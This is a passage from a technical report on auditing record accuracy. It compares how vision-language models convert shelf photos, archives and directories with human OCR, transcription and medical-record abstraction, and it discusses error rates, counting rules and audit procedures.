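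| FSC-147 | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 27.3 | 24.5 | +21.8 |

Deletion lowered the set error in all nine combinations on the shelves, but raised it in seven of the nine on FSC-147, where the models' main fault was leaving objects out. On the shelves, using Sonnet as the second reader gave the bigger improvement, but it also removed 43 correctly located products per photograph. Someone who relies on the inventory to find missing stock might prefer the smaller improvement.

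Users can't know R without looking at some photographs. Shi and colleagues tested how many photographs users would need by estimating the share of real entries from five labelled images and predicting whether deletion would help on the others. The prediction was right 83% of the time overall and 96% on the shelves. A simple default of deleting except on FSC-147 was right 85% of the time. The default relies on earlier tests of the same kind of image, so labelling a few photographs is most useful when no such tests exist.

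### Detecting, judging and repairing

Shi and colleagues separate three problems that are easy to confuse. *Detecting* means finding out that a report is wrong, *judging* means deciding which of two reports is more accurate, and *repairing* means producing a better one.

Comparing two lists of the same shelf can reveal errors without an answer key, because if the lists differ, at least one is wrong. For objects located by points, the researchers prove that if ten entries have no match in the other list, even under a generous matching rule, the two lists together contain at least ten errors. But two identical lists can both be wrong, and models do make some of the same errors.

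The study's figures on how many errors a second model detects come from a different task, clicking on computer screens. GPT-6.1 received a screenshot and an instruction and had to give the point to click. It missed the target on 23 of 260 items. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, chose a clearly different point on 14 of those 23, so comparing the two models caught 61% of the misses. Calling GPT-6.1 a second time caught only 4 (17%), because the model usually repeated its mistake.

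The second model also raised more alarms, about 37 compared with 11 for the repeated call. When the researchers set both to flag about 7% of items, the second model caught 9 misses and the repeated call caught 6. The second model's advantage is therefore smaller than the gap between 61% and 17%, and a difference of three misses could be due to chance. The click test can't show how many dropped or fabricated entries a second model would catch in a list of objects.

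Judging is harder, and Shi and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a correct judgment from the outputs alone. Suppose one model lists 40 boxes on a shelf, and another lists the same 40 plus one more at the back. The extra box could be real or a reflection, and the models could write the same lists in both cases. A rule that uses only the lists must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Asking a third model doesn't help if its output is also the same in both cases.

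A similar argument works when the outputs are only nearly the same. If two shelves differ by one item, and a model has at most a 1% chance of listing that item each time it reads the photograph, then the chance that the item makes the outputs differ over three readings is at most 3%. A test that accepts the complete record 95% of the time must therefore also accept the record that omits the item at least 92% of the time.

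In the study's four object-detection datasets, including the shelves and FSC-147, 76% to 99% of a model's misses recurred in every repeated call. Agreement between calls is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from agreement, but they rely on assumptions, such as nearly independent errors, that can't be confirmed from the outputs.

A repair needs correct information, which can come from the list that accompanies a wrong stated count or from a closer view. The researchers cut each of 30 shelf photographs into four overlapping pieces, had the models read each piece, and deleted entries from the full-photograph list that the pieces should have confirmed but didn't. Under a looser overlap rule of 0.5, this lowered the set error by 45.5% for GPT-6.1 and 36.6% for Sonnet 5.5. It raised the set error by 37.9% for Gemini 3.8, because more than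 half of the entries deleted from its lists were real.

Selection programs often fail to pick out the right entries even when the model's readings contain them. Perfect selection of entries from three readings by the same model could have removed a median of 45% of the set error, but selection programs trained on labelled images removed only 16%.

### Adding an object detector

An object detector, a program trained to draw labelled boxes around objects, can supply a second source of evidence. In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the detector YOLOv13x on each image and added its findings to a VLM's prompt as text such as "bowl 1 lower-left: 0.95", where the final number is the detector's confidence. They tested five small open models on yes/no questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?"

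Combining the best model, Ovis2.5-2B, with the detector raised its score from 74.7% to 81.3%. The detector alone scored 72.8%. Three other models improved by 6 to 8 percentage points, while InternVL3.5-1B fell from 64.0% to 62.5%.

The VLMs' accuracy depended on the quality of the detector's list. When Chen and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it reported more objects that weren't there, and the VLMs' accuracy fell by 1 to 17 points. Including every possible detection to avoid omissions can therefore make the results worse. The test doesn't show whether a detector would help a larger model. It also doesn't show whether one would make a full inventory more complete, because answering a yes/no question about two bowls is much easier than listing everything on a shelf.

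### Asking for entries that a program can count

The practical lesson from the drawn scenes is to ask the model for one entry per object, including its position, and count the entries with a program. In the prompt that Shi and colleagues recommend, the model scans the image row by row and lists each object's class and position before giving counts for the listed objects. The prompt includes the allowed class names, and a program corrects known variants of them, such as "diamond".

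This procedure reduced the error on the drawn scenes from 10.84 to 1.60 for GPT-6.1 and from 35.02 to 0.42 for Sonnet 5.5, compared with the stated counts from a prompt that asked for the counts first. It cost about as much as one ordinary call. Asking for the counts three times and taking the median reduced the error by only 23% for GPT-6.1 and 1% for Sonnet 5.5.

Locations also make a record easier to audit in both directions. A reviewer can go to each listed position for the record-to-source check and draw all the positions on the photograph for the source-to-record check.

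But asking for locations doesn't reliably make the count more accurate. When Jia and colleagues asked for a list of points along with the count, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% on photographs with 2 to 10 objects, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 52% to 47% on the dense photographs, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 52% to 26% on the dots.

Their marking experiment also gives a reason not to trust the list count automatically. When a model's final number differed from the number of marks it had made, the final number was closer to the true count in 83% of cases. The models could not delete marks, so they could correct for an extra one only by changing the final number. Users should therefore compare both counts with hand counts of a few photographs before choosing one, and repeat the comparison when they change the model or its reasoning setting.

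## What large conversions of real archives showed

A library or research team that converts an archive for its own use has no answer key for the whole collection, so it has to measure accuracy by checking a sample by hand or comparing the result with another version of the same material. More than once, the other version has turned out to contain errors too.

### Names and numbers in old newspapers

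The British Library used OCR to make 2 million pages from 48 nineteenth-century newspapers searchable. Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, audited roughly 1% of the pages. They picked two 100-word passages from each audited page, had a data-entry company type each passage twice, and compared the typed words with the OCR text.

Companies that sell OCR usually quote its character accuracy, the share of characters it gets right. Tanner and colleagues wanted to know whether readers would find what they searched for, and character accuracy is a poor guide to that. On a page of 1,000 five-letter words, 90% character accuracy means 500 wrong characters. These could be spread across 500 words with one wrong letter each, or fall in only 100 words with every letter wrong.

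The audit therefore scored words as well as characters. It also gave separate scores for "significant words" (all but about 150 common ones such as "the"), capitalized significant words (mostly names), and groups of digits. The Burney Collection in the last column consists of newspapers from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

| Share the OCR got right | Nineteenth-century newspapers | Burney Collection |
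|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| All words | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Significant words | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Significant words with a capital | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Groups of digits | 64.1% | 59.3% |

On the nineteenth-century pages, the OCR got about five in six characters right but more than a third of the names and numbers wrong. Tanner and colleagues suggest that significant words are harder because they tend to be longer and are often missing from the software's dictionary. The accuracy figures are an upper limit, because the researchers chose clear passages and avoided tables and lists. Results for a column of prices or a list of deaths were probably worse.

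If the wrong characters had been spread evenly, only about 41% of five-letter words would have been right. In fact 78% of all words were right, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of badly garbled words. Someone reading the text would notice many of these, but someone searching for a surname would not, because the page would be missing from the results. A name is easier to find if it is repeated. If each mention has a 63.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a search has a 95% chance of finding an article that mentions the name three times. Repetition rarely helps with lists of births, where a name usually appears only once.

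VLMs have since made far fewer character errors on similar material. *Reading the unreadable* (Bourne, 2025) used the VLM Pixtral 12B to convert about 84,000 pages of nineteenth-century periodicals into 321 million words. In its tests, Pixtral had a median character error rate of 1%, a fifth of the next best system's.

Pixtral received only the parts of each page inside boxes drawn around blocks of text, so the 1% does not include text the boxes missed. People drew the boxes for the 31 test pages from this collection. For the full conversion, a separate program drew them, and another adjusted them and removed the very short ones. Bourne checked the boxes separately by measuring how much of the printed area they covered.

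### The scanner that changed digits

In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine. The copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the machine had replaced some of the numbers with other, perfectly legible ones. He found a second case in a table of costs, where a 65 had become an 85. Such tables usually list the numbers in ascending order, and this one no longer did.

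Text recognition was switched off, so the machine was supposed to store only a picture of the page. The fault lay in how it made the file smaller:

1. The software cuts the image into small pieces, such as single characters.
2. It groups the pieces that look alike.
3. It stores one piece from each group.
4. When it rebuilds the page, it puts the stored piece wherever a member of the group used to be.

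If the software puts a 6 in a group whose stored piece is an 8, the rebuilt page has an 8 there. The 8 looks sharp because it is a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. Some versions of this method also store the differences between each original piece and its replacement, which restores the 6. Kriesel, who couldn't see Xerox's code, concluded that its machines left out this step.

Xerox at first recommended its factory settings to avoid the problem. Kriesel then reproduced the fault with the factory compression setting and a higher resolution than Xerox required. In *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, he reported that Xerox had found a bug affecting all compression modes. The next day, in a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) still called substitutions "unlikely" in normal office documents at the factory settings. Xerox linked them to "stress documents", such as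 pages with small type or stray marks, but Kriesel said they also affected small characters that were perfectly readable. Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) announced the first repairs on 22 August.

By then the bug was eight years old, and Kriesel estimated that hundreds of thousands of the affected machines were in use. In 2015, Germany's information-security agency prohibited federal agencies from using this kind of compression for legally significant scans (Johnson, 2015, *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*).

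The Xerox fault is a precedent for silent substitution by VLMs, although the cause was different. Xerox's software matched shapes and could only reuse pieces of the same page, while a VLM can also write words that appear nowhere on it. In both cases the output looks clean, and a reader has no reason to doubt one digit more than another. Kriesel noticed the errors only because the wrong numbers conflicted with something else on the page, and he would probably have missed a wrong number on an isolated label.

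Scanning the page again would have exposed the fault only on some machines. The WorkCentre 7535 produced the same wrong numbers every time, while the WorkCentre 7556 produced different ones in each of three runs.

The fault also means that an auditor can't rely on the scan as the source. If a clerk types 85 from a faulty scan and an auditor compares the entry with the same scan, the two will match. Only the paper shows the correct number, 65, and an office that has thrown the paper away can't recover it.

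### When the reference is wrong

The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, encountered a faulty reference when it tested Gemini Flash 3.5, a 2026 model. The consortium describes the test in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* Despite the title, the comparison covered about 70,000 words from one document, the 317-page final report of a Canadian public inquiry.

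The PDF had a text layer, which is the stored text that a screen reader reads aloud. The testers exported this layer and treated it as the correct version. Leaving out tables, they compared each paragraph of at least 100 characters word by word with the matching paragraph in Gemini's output. The two versions differed in 3.34% of the words, so Gemini appeared to get about one word in 30 wrong.

When the testers checked the differences against the printed page, most of the faults were in the text layer. It had about 478 words with a leftover hyphen from a line break, such as "estab-lished", and about 175 with a capital V, I or X stored in lower case, such as "COvID-19". A second extraction program produced the same faulty capitals, which ruled out a fault in the export program. Both programs read the same text layer, so their agreement couldn't show which spelling was on the page.

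These cases add up to about 650, which is less than the headline figure of 3.34% of 70,000 words, or about 2,300. One case may count as several different words, but a complete breakdown would make the conclusion easier to check.

The testers found four genuine changes by Gemini. It corrected the typing error "theme" to "them", changed "came" to "come", respelled a name in the Mi'kmaq language and turned the surname Mae into Mac. The testers then told Gemini to copy the text exactly, even where it was clearly wrong, and ran the conversion five more times. Gemini made between zero and two changes in each run. The DAISY Consortium's list of these changes includes new spellings of two Mi'kmaq names, although the Consortium concludes that no names or places changed.

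Four changes in 70,000 words is a very low rate, but it applies only to long paragraphs of clear, modern prose. The test left out tables and short lines, which contain the data for most records. It also compared only paragraphs that had a counterpart, so it would have missed any paragraph that Gemini dropped altogether.

The other tools in the test made more serious changes. Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five of its runs, and Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven. Equalify Reflow, which has a Claude model edit each page, turned Highway 4 into Highway 2 in one run out of five. As with the two Xerox machines, a second run would probably have revealed the highway error but not the change to "dentist".

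References made by hand also contain errors. For the June 2026 version of *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2025) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to convert tables of early twentieth-century vehicle registrations in US counties, then compared the results with a human transcription. On the 285 tables held out for the final test, 95.4% of the cells matched exactly, 1.4% were missing and 3.3% had a different number.

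When the model and the human transcription disagreed during development, the researchers looked at the scan. Sometimes the human transcription was wrong, for instance because of a mistyped digit, and they corrected it. This improves the reference, but it can't catch errors that the model and the transcriber share. To find those, the researchers would also have to check a random sample of the cells where the two agree.

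The comparison was still very useful for finding faults that depended on the layout of these tables. With early instructions, the model sometimes invented numbers for empty cells. When a long table continued in a second set of columns on the same page, the model often skipped the second set. The researchers added instructions for both cases.

The output format also affected the error rate. On a fifth of the final test tables, Bäcker-Peral and colleagues asked for plain comma-separated text instead of JSON with an enforced schema. The error rate rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, almost entirely because more values were missing. In the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues, enforcing a schema had often made the output fail, mainly because providers rejected the more complex schemas. Enforcement may have worked better for the vehicle tables because their schema was simpler.

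Bäcker-Peral and colleagues also tested whether the remaining errors would change a study's conclusions by running eight statistical models on both the machine data and the human transcription. The main effect had the same sign and statistical significance in all eight, and its size did not differ significantly in six. Half of the wrong numbers were within 5.5% of the right one, so the errors did little harm to estimates based on thousands of cells, but someone who looks up the number of cars in one county could still get a wrong figure.

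### Physicians in the wrong town

The *American Medical Directory* was a printed register of physicians in the United States. Its 1912 and 1921 editions have roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared the output of five methods of converting these editions with a manual transcription from 2022. For that transcription, two people typed each entry independently and a third settled the differences.

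The first workflow used the model gemini-2.0-flash to find the towns and names in text from a commercial OCR service and to read the other details from the page image. The second was a parser, a program that splits the same OCR text into entries and fields using fixed rules, which coding agents had written. The third combined the results of the first two, field by field. The other two used the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one with the commercial OCR text and the other with text from the open OCR model Chandra.

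The table gives each workflow's precision and recall against the manual transcription.

| Workflow | 1912 precision | 1912 recall | 1921 precision | 1921 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 94.89% | 94.42% | 94.11% | 94.13% |
| Parser | 97.54% | 97.36% | 96.72% | 97.45% |
| Gemini and parser combined | 97.72% | 97.80% | 98.04% | 98.28% |
| DeepSeek, commercial OCR | 97.73% | 95.87% | 96.06% | 95.09% |
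| DeepSeek, open OCR | 96.49% | 93.58% | 94.92% | 92.73% |

The parser did better than Gemini in both editions, and combining the two did slightly better still because they failed on partly different entries. The Gemini model was already old when the researchers ran it in January and February 2026, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules beat current VLMs. Google shut the model down in June, so nobody can repeat the test.

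The directory lists physicians under town headings, and the entries themselves don't include the town. If a program misses a heading, it assigns every physician listed there to the previous town, even if their names, birth years and medical schools are all right. The heading may also be in another column or on an earlier page, so a program that reads each page separately can lose it.

For 1921, Gemini's workflow produced 116,883 entries that matched the manual transcription by name, but about 10,700 of them (9%) had a different city or none. The parser had the same problem in about 1,800 of its 120,998 matched entries (1.5%). Not all of these errors come from misread headings, because the Gemini workflow also had to join two separate lists and could attach the wrong town at that stage.

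An auditor who checks entries at random can still estimate how many physicians are in the wrong town. But the errors come in groups, so 50 entries from one page provide much less information than 50 from different pages. The directory also prints the number of physicians under some town headings, so a program can check the converted entries against that total.

Some of the improvement in location data came from the manual transcription. For 1921, the county in the combined table matched the transcription about 91% of the time. A cleaning rule raised this to about 97%, but the researchers had chosen the rule by comparing its results with the transcription, so it might help less on another directory.

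The commercial OCR and Gemini cost about €0.03 per page in total, while manual transcription cost €14.70 per page. For the 2,242 pages that the typists delivered, that is about €75 compared with €32,957. The machine figure excludes the time people spent building the workflow and reviewing its output. Manually transcribing 1% of the pages to check the output would cost about €330 at the typists' price, more than four times the machine cost of converting all the pages.

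### Agreement with a transcription of unknown accuracy

Dahl and colleagues stress that their percentages measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows the error rate of the manual transcription. They illustrate the difference with a simple formula. If the machine is wrong with probability *e*ₘ and the typists with probability *e*ᵣ, and if their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong value, then:

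agreement = (1 − *e*ₘ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

Suppose the typists' version and the machine's version agree on 97% of the values. If the typists made no errors, the machine was wrong 3% of the time. If the typists were wrong 2% of the time, the machine was wrong only about 1% of the time. If the typists and the machine sometimes made the same mistake, the machine's error rate could be higher than 3%, because shared errors count as agreement.

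The unmatched entries are just as hard to interpret. For 1921, 1,569 manual entries had no counterpart in the combined table, and 2,327 entries in the combined table had no counterpart in the manual transcription. These figures can't be read as counts of dropped and invented physicians, because the matching program required the same name on the same page, and a single misread letter in a surname could leave one unmatched entry on each side. Some of the extra entries in the combined table may also be real physicians whom the typists missed.

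The typists skipped some entries. They worked from poorer scans than the machines did and marked the places they couldn't read. Dahl and colleagues left the affected pages out of their main results but scored them separately. On the affected 1921 pages, the parser's precision was 86.5%, about ten points lower than on the others, while its recall stayed at 97.4%. Precision fell largely because the parser listed physicians the typists had skipped. Without the typists' marks, a researcher could easily have mistaken these entries for fabrications.

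If both the typists and the machine missed a physician, the omission affects neither precision nor recall. A recall of 98% therefore means 98% of the physicians the typists recorded, which may be a smaller share of those in the printed directory. Agreement between the workflows can't show that no one was missed, because four of the five used the same commercial OCR text. If the OCR skipped a line, all four could lose the same physician.

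*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) discusses how a well-designed validation sample can support sound conclusions even when an AI system's errors are biased. Dahl and colleagues plan to build a separate sample of verified entries and to check the disagreements against the page images. This check will show which version was right in each case, but only a fresh reading of whole pages can reveal physicians missing from both.

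## Audits of medical records copied by people

Dahl and colleagues didn't know how many errors their typists had made. Medical researchers have published error rates for human copying since the 1970s, because many clinical studies take their data from patients' charts.

In the usual method, *medical record abstraction*, a trained abstractor searches a chart and fills in a form with the data a study needs. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* (Zozus, Pieper and colleagues, 2015) points out that only part of this work is copying. The abstractor may also have to interpret, categorise, summarise or calculate. For example, a chart might give different weights for a baby in a nurse's note, a daily table and a discharge letter, while the form has room for only one.

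In 155 articles, Zozus and colleagues found 292 distinct factors that might affect accuracy, such as a lack of training or the same information appearing in several places. They concluded that training people beforehand probably helps, but that somebody also has to measure accuracy during the work.

### How an audit works

The 2022 hospital audit by Garza and colleagues, which found errors in 3.04% of filled-in fields, is a good example of the procedure. Staff at 30 US sites abstracted the charts of 1,808 newborns with opioid withdrawal, and the audit covered 215 of these cases. It had five steps:

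1. **Sample.** The coordinating centre took each site's first three cases and then one random case out of every 25.
2. **Re-abstract.** A second person at the site filled in the form from the chart, as if the case were new.
3. **Compare.** A script listed every discrepancy between the two versions.
4. **Adjudicate.** Staff looked up each discrepancy in the chart. They counted an error only if the first abstractor's entry disagreed with the chart.
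5. **Report.** The centre calculated the error rate and sent it to the site with a plan for correcting and preventing errors.

The script found 2,394 discrepancies, but only 573 of them (24%) were errors by the first abstractor. Without adjudication, the fourth step, the audit would have reported a discrepancy in 12.7% of the filled-in fields, about four times the error rate.

Because staff looked up only the discrepancies, the audit missed any error that both abstractors made. Zozus, Young and colleagues describe the preparations for this study in *Training as an Intervention to Decrease Medical Record Abstraction Errors Multicenter Studies*, and warn that repeated comparison can "force consistency at the expense of accuracy". Two abstractors who learn to resolve an unclear chart the same way will have fewer discrepancies, whether or not they are right.

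### What counts as one error

Auditors in clinical research usually report errors per 10,000 fields, where 50 errors is a rate of 0.5%. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, explains why raw error counts can be misleading. If an auditor finds 10 errors in 100 demographic fields and 20 errors in 400 vital-sign fields, the vital signs have more errors but half the error rate (500 per 10,000 compared with 1,000).

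Error rates can also be misleading because they depend on which fields are counted. In another of the chapter's examples, two companies each find 10 errors in the same database. One company counts fields that the software fills in automatically, such as the study number, and divides by 100,000. The other leaves them out and divides by 50,000, so it reports twice the error rate for the same data.

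The numerator of an error rate also depends on how auditors count errors. If a date has the wrong month and the wrong year, an auditor could count one error or two. If a clerk mistypes a patient's number once and the software copies it onto 20 pages, the count could be one or 20. Auditors also differ in how large an error must be to count. The HIV clinic audit in *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data* treated a date within six days of the right one as a minor error and left minor errors out of its error rate.

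Choices such as which fields to count can change an error rate by more than a factor of two. Zozus, Young and colleagues tested 69 abstractors on a practice chart and counted 208 errors. That was 95 errors per 10,000 fields counting every field on the form, but 471 per 10,000 counting only the fields that had anything to fill in.

A limit on acceptable errors is hard to interpret without knowing how the errors were counted. According to *Measuring Data Quality*, a popular limit is 50 errors per 10,000 fields overall, with a limit of 0 to 10 for the most important variables. The chapter recommends describing the sampling and the calculation in enough detail for a reader to reproduce both.

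### Checking against the form or the chart

In a traditional clinical trial, someone copies data from the chart onto a paper form, and then someone types the form into a database. A *form-level audit* compares the database with the form, while a *source-level audit* compares the database with the chart.

Suppose a chart gives a baby's birth weight as 3.1 kg and its weight a week later as 2.9 kg. The abstractor writes 2.9 in the form's box for birth weight, and the typist copies it correctly into the database. A form-level audit finds no error, because the database and the form both have 2.9. It can only find errors made after the form was filled in, so it misses every error the abstractor made in reading or judging the chart.

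In *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008) compared published audit results and found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields in form-level audits and 976 in source-level audits, about 70 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates the effect of changing the audit, because the averages come from different studies. Most of the source-level results came from patient registries, where the data may have been harder to collect. Nahm and colleagues also had three trials with both kinds of audit, and the gaps there were much smaller:

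| Trial | Form-level errors per 10,000 | Source-level errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 6 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Trial 7 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| Trial 8 | 20.3 | 40.5 |

These were trials of addiction treatment, and the clinics often wrote the original data on structured worksheets, so there was little to search for or interpret. Source-level audits of four newer trials in the same network found an average of 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields. In an epilepsy trial with complicated hospital charts, the same centre found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or 428 per 10,000. That sample came from five patients, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result fits the explanation that searching a complex chart causes most of the errors.

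### Missing values and values without a source

A source-level audit can also distinguish types of error. The HIV audit team visited seven clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean and checked 4,223 values from 184 patients' charts.

| Finding | Values | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,581 | 84.8% |
| Minor error | 66 | 1.6% |
| Major error | 171 | 4.0% |
| In the chart but missing from the database | 274 | 6.5% |
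| In the database but not in the chart | 131 | 3.1% |

Omissions made up almost half of the 576 errors that counted towards the error rate. A record-to-source check would have missed them.

Many of the 131 values without a source probably weren't fabricated. Three clinics didn't routinely keep the original laboratory reports, so the auditors couldn't confirm some genuine results. An auditor can call a value a fabrication only if the source is complete.

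In the same network's 2013–14 audits, the auditors first compared the database with the charts. *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* describes how they then searched the charts for values or whole visits missing from the database.

In the first round of audits, the coordinating centre drew its sample of patients from the database, so it could find a weight missing from a patient's record but couldn't detect patients whom a clinic had never entered. Garza and colleagues' 2022 audit had the same limitation, because it sampled from cases that staff had already entered.

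### Error rates in 93 papers

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) assembled the largest collection of these audits in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and found 350 citations, of which 54 remained after they removed duplicates and screened the abstracts. Following references and related links added 70 more. They read these 124 papers in full and kept 93, which dated from 1978 to 2008.

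Some papers covered several databases or steps, so the 93 papers provided 124 error rates. Garza and colleagues dropped nine statistical outliers, which left 84 papers, and combined the remaining rates into a weighted average for each method.

| Method | Starting point | Range of rates | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Patient's chart | 0.70% to 27.84% | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |
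| Optical scanning | Paper form | 0.02% to 3.58% | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| Single entry (one typist) | Structured form | 0.04% to 6.50% | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Double entry (two typists, and a third person to settle differences) | Structured form | 0.04% to 0.33% | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |

The pooled error rate for abstraction is about 23 times the rate for single entry. An abstractor has to find the answer in the medical record, whereas a typist copies an answer that somebody has already put on a form, so the ratio doesn't measure how careful each group is. A study that uses both steps can accumulate errors from both.

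The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty about each method's average, not the range of rates a new project should expect. For abstraction, the interval is 5.51% to 7.72%. Results varied considerably within all four methods. For abstraction, the I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies is due to real differences rather than chance in sampling, was 99.8% in a later analysis. The average is so poor a prediction for any one hospital that the hospital's own rate could easily be 1% or 20%.

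The evidence behind the averages is also weak. Only eight of the 93 papers compared methods or had some other comparator, and most just reported an error rate alongside the results of a clinical study. Differences in error rates between methods could therefore reflect differences between the teams that chose them. Trials that assign people to single or double extraction are better evidence of how those two methods compare. Garza and colleagues also expect that teams with low error rates were more likely to publish them, so the true rates may be higher.

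The review itself depended on abstraction, since one person copied the error counts out of the papers. At least a year later, the same person repeated the work for 10% of the papers. Reliability was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors.

The review stops at 2008 because clinics were then switching from paper forms to entering data directly into web-based systems, and later papers seldom described their procedures clearly enough. The scanning results come from the software of that period, including programs that only detect ticks in boxes, so they can't be used to predict the accuracy of current OCR or VLMs.

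### Training, repeated checks and feedback

The 2022 study aimed to reduce abstraction errors as well as measure them. Before it began, the 69 abstractors attended training and then each abstracted two standard charts with known answers. Sixteen of them (23%) made more than eight errors across both charts and had to try at least one more chart. Everybody received the training, so the study couldn't measure how much it helped. Some instructions also caused problems. For example, some abstractors were unsure whether a transfer to another hospital counted as a discharge, although the guidelines defined it.

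During the study, each site stopped entering data whenever a check was due and waited for the result. A site with an error rate above 4.93% had to repeat the check on three more cases, and had to be retrained if it failed again. Twelve of the 30 sites had to repeat at least one check. Garza and colleagues estimate that, besides the second abstraction, each check took a one-hour meeting, up to half an hour of preparation and 30 to 90 minutes for the report.

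The error rate in filled-in fields fell by an average of 0.51 percentage points with each further check (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.88). This is consistent with people learning from feedback, but it could also reflect a change in which sites were checked. Only sites with at least 150 cases reached the seventh check, so the later averages come from fewer and larger sites, which may have been better at abstraction from the start.

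In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Garza, Williams and colleagues then compared the study with 71 abstraction error rates from 64 of the older papers, minus five outliers. Their figures differ slightly from the 2022 ones because they calculated a rate for each site and pooled the results.

| | Error rate | 95% confidence interval | I² |
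|---|---|---|---|
| Older papers | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 99.8% |
| 2022 study, all fields | 1.04% | 0.77% to 1.19% | 88.9% |
| 2022 study, filled-in fields | 2.57% | 1.88% to 3.35% | 89.7% |

The difference was 5.53 percentage points with all fields in the denominator and 4.00 points with only filled-in fields. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but their cause isn't established, because no group of hospitals did the same abstraction without the training and checks. The older papers covered other diseases, other forms and, in many cases, paper charts, and they counted errors in different ways. Several of the 2022 abstractors were nurses who knew both the patients' condition and their hospital's record system. Auditors who look up only discrepancies will also find fewer errors than auditors who compare every field with the chart.

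Other evidence on checking is mixed. *Implementing a Pilot Chart Abstraction Period Improves the Overall Accuracy Rate* describes 15 cancer studies in which reviewers checked an early batch of charts and retrained the abstractors on the variables they got wrong. Average accuracy rose from 94.5% in the pilot to 97.1% afterwards, so the error rate fell by almost half. These studies had no control group either, and people may improve with practice alone. In the addiction trials, Nahm and colleagues expected sites with more outside monitoring to have fewer errors. They found no such relationship, but with only four trials they could easily have missed one.

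### What carries over to records made by VLMs

The same counting rules apply to VLM records. Before checking a record, auditors should decide whether blank fields count, how far a date may be off, and whether a wrong heading that affects 50 rows is one error or 50. The HIV audit's separate codes for missing values and values without a source are also worth keeping, because they correspond closely to omissions and fabrications.

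The distinction between form-level and source-level audits applies to any conversion with more than one step. If OCR software reads a page and a language model turns the text into a table, comparing the table with the OCR text is a form-level audit. It can find a row that the model dropped, but not a line that the OCR skipped. To find the skipped line, an auditor has to compare the table with the page, or with the shelf itself if the photograph might not show everything. For clinical data that pass through many steps, *Measuring Data Quality* similarly recommends comparing the final result directly with the original for at least a sample of cases.

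The pooled rates also give a rough human benchmark, as long as the tasks match. For a VLM that copies clearly printed forms, the closer comparison is with typists working from forms, whose pooled error rate was 0.29%. If the VLM got 3% of the fields wrong, its error rate would be about ten times theirs, though less than half the 6.57% for abstraction. The abstraction rate is more relevant to a model that has to search a long patient file and choose between conflicting values.

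Early audits may be even more useful for VLMs than for people. Nahm and colleagues scheduled their first audit for when a site had enrolled 20% to 30% of its patients. By then there was enough data to check, and too much for staff to tidy up just for the audit, but still time to prevent further errors. When they found an error with a common cause, they searched the rest of the database for it. A VLM could finish an entire archive before anyone has checked a page, so its operator has to stop it after the first batch to allow an early audit. Searching for common causes is also likely to help, since a VLM can repeat an error across many records, as the small model did when it wrote the same date on all 400 checks.

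The benefits of feedback are much less certain to carry over to VLMs. An abstractor who learns that a transfer isn't a discharge can apply the rule to the next chart. A VLM doesn't ordinarily learn from an audit report, so someone has to change its instructions, its training or the software around it, and these changes don't always work. In the John Hancock study, new instructions barely improved GPT-4.1's dates, while extra training helped a small model much more.

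A company that offers a VLM over the internet can update or withdraw it, as Google did with the Gemini model that converted the physicians' directory. The old version's error rate may not apply to a new version, just as one abstractor's error rate may not apply to another. A downloaded model doesn't change in this way, but its error rate can still rise when the documents change.

One HIV clinic cleaned and re-abstracted its data after the first audit, and its error rate fell from 34% to 17%. Redoing the work is much cheaper with a VLM, which can reread a page for a few cents, than with people, who have to go through the charts again. The second audit should use new pages, because instructions that fix the errors in the first sample may not work as well on the rest of the archive.

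## Double keying and double checking by people

Double entry had the lowest error rate of the methods in the audits that Garza and colleagues pooled. In double entry, or *double keying*, two people copy the same source independently and a program compares their versions. Differences between the versions can reveal errors without an answer key.

### The procedure

1. One typist copies the source into a file or database.
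2. A second typist copies the same source without seeing the first version.
3. A program lines up the two versions and lists the differences.
4. A third person looks up each difference in the source and decides what the record should say.

A second typist who could see the first version might copy its mistakes. The staff of a vaccine trial in the Philippines, described in *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*, therefore kept the first and second entries in separate databases.

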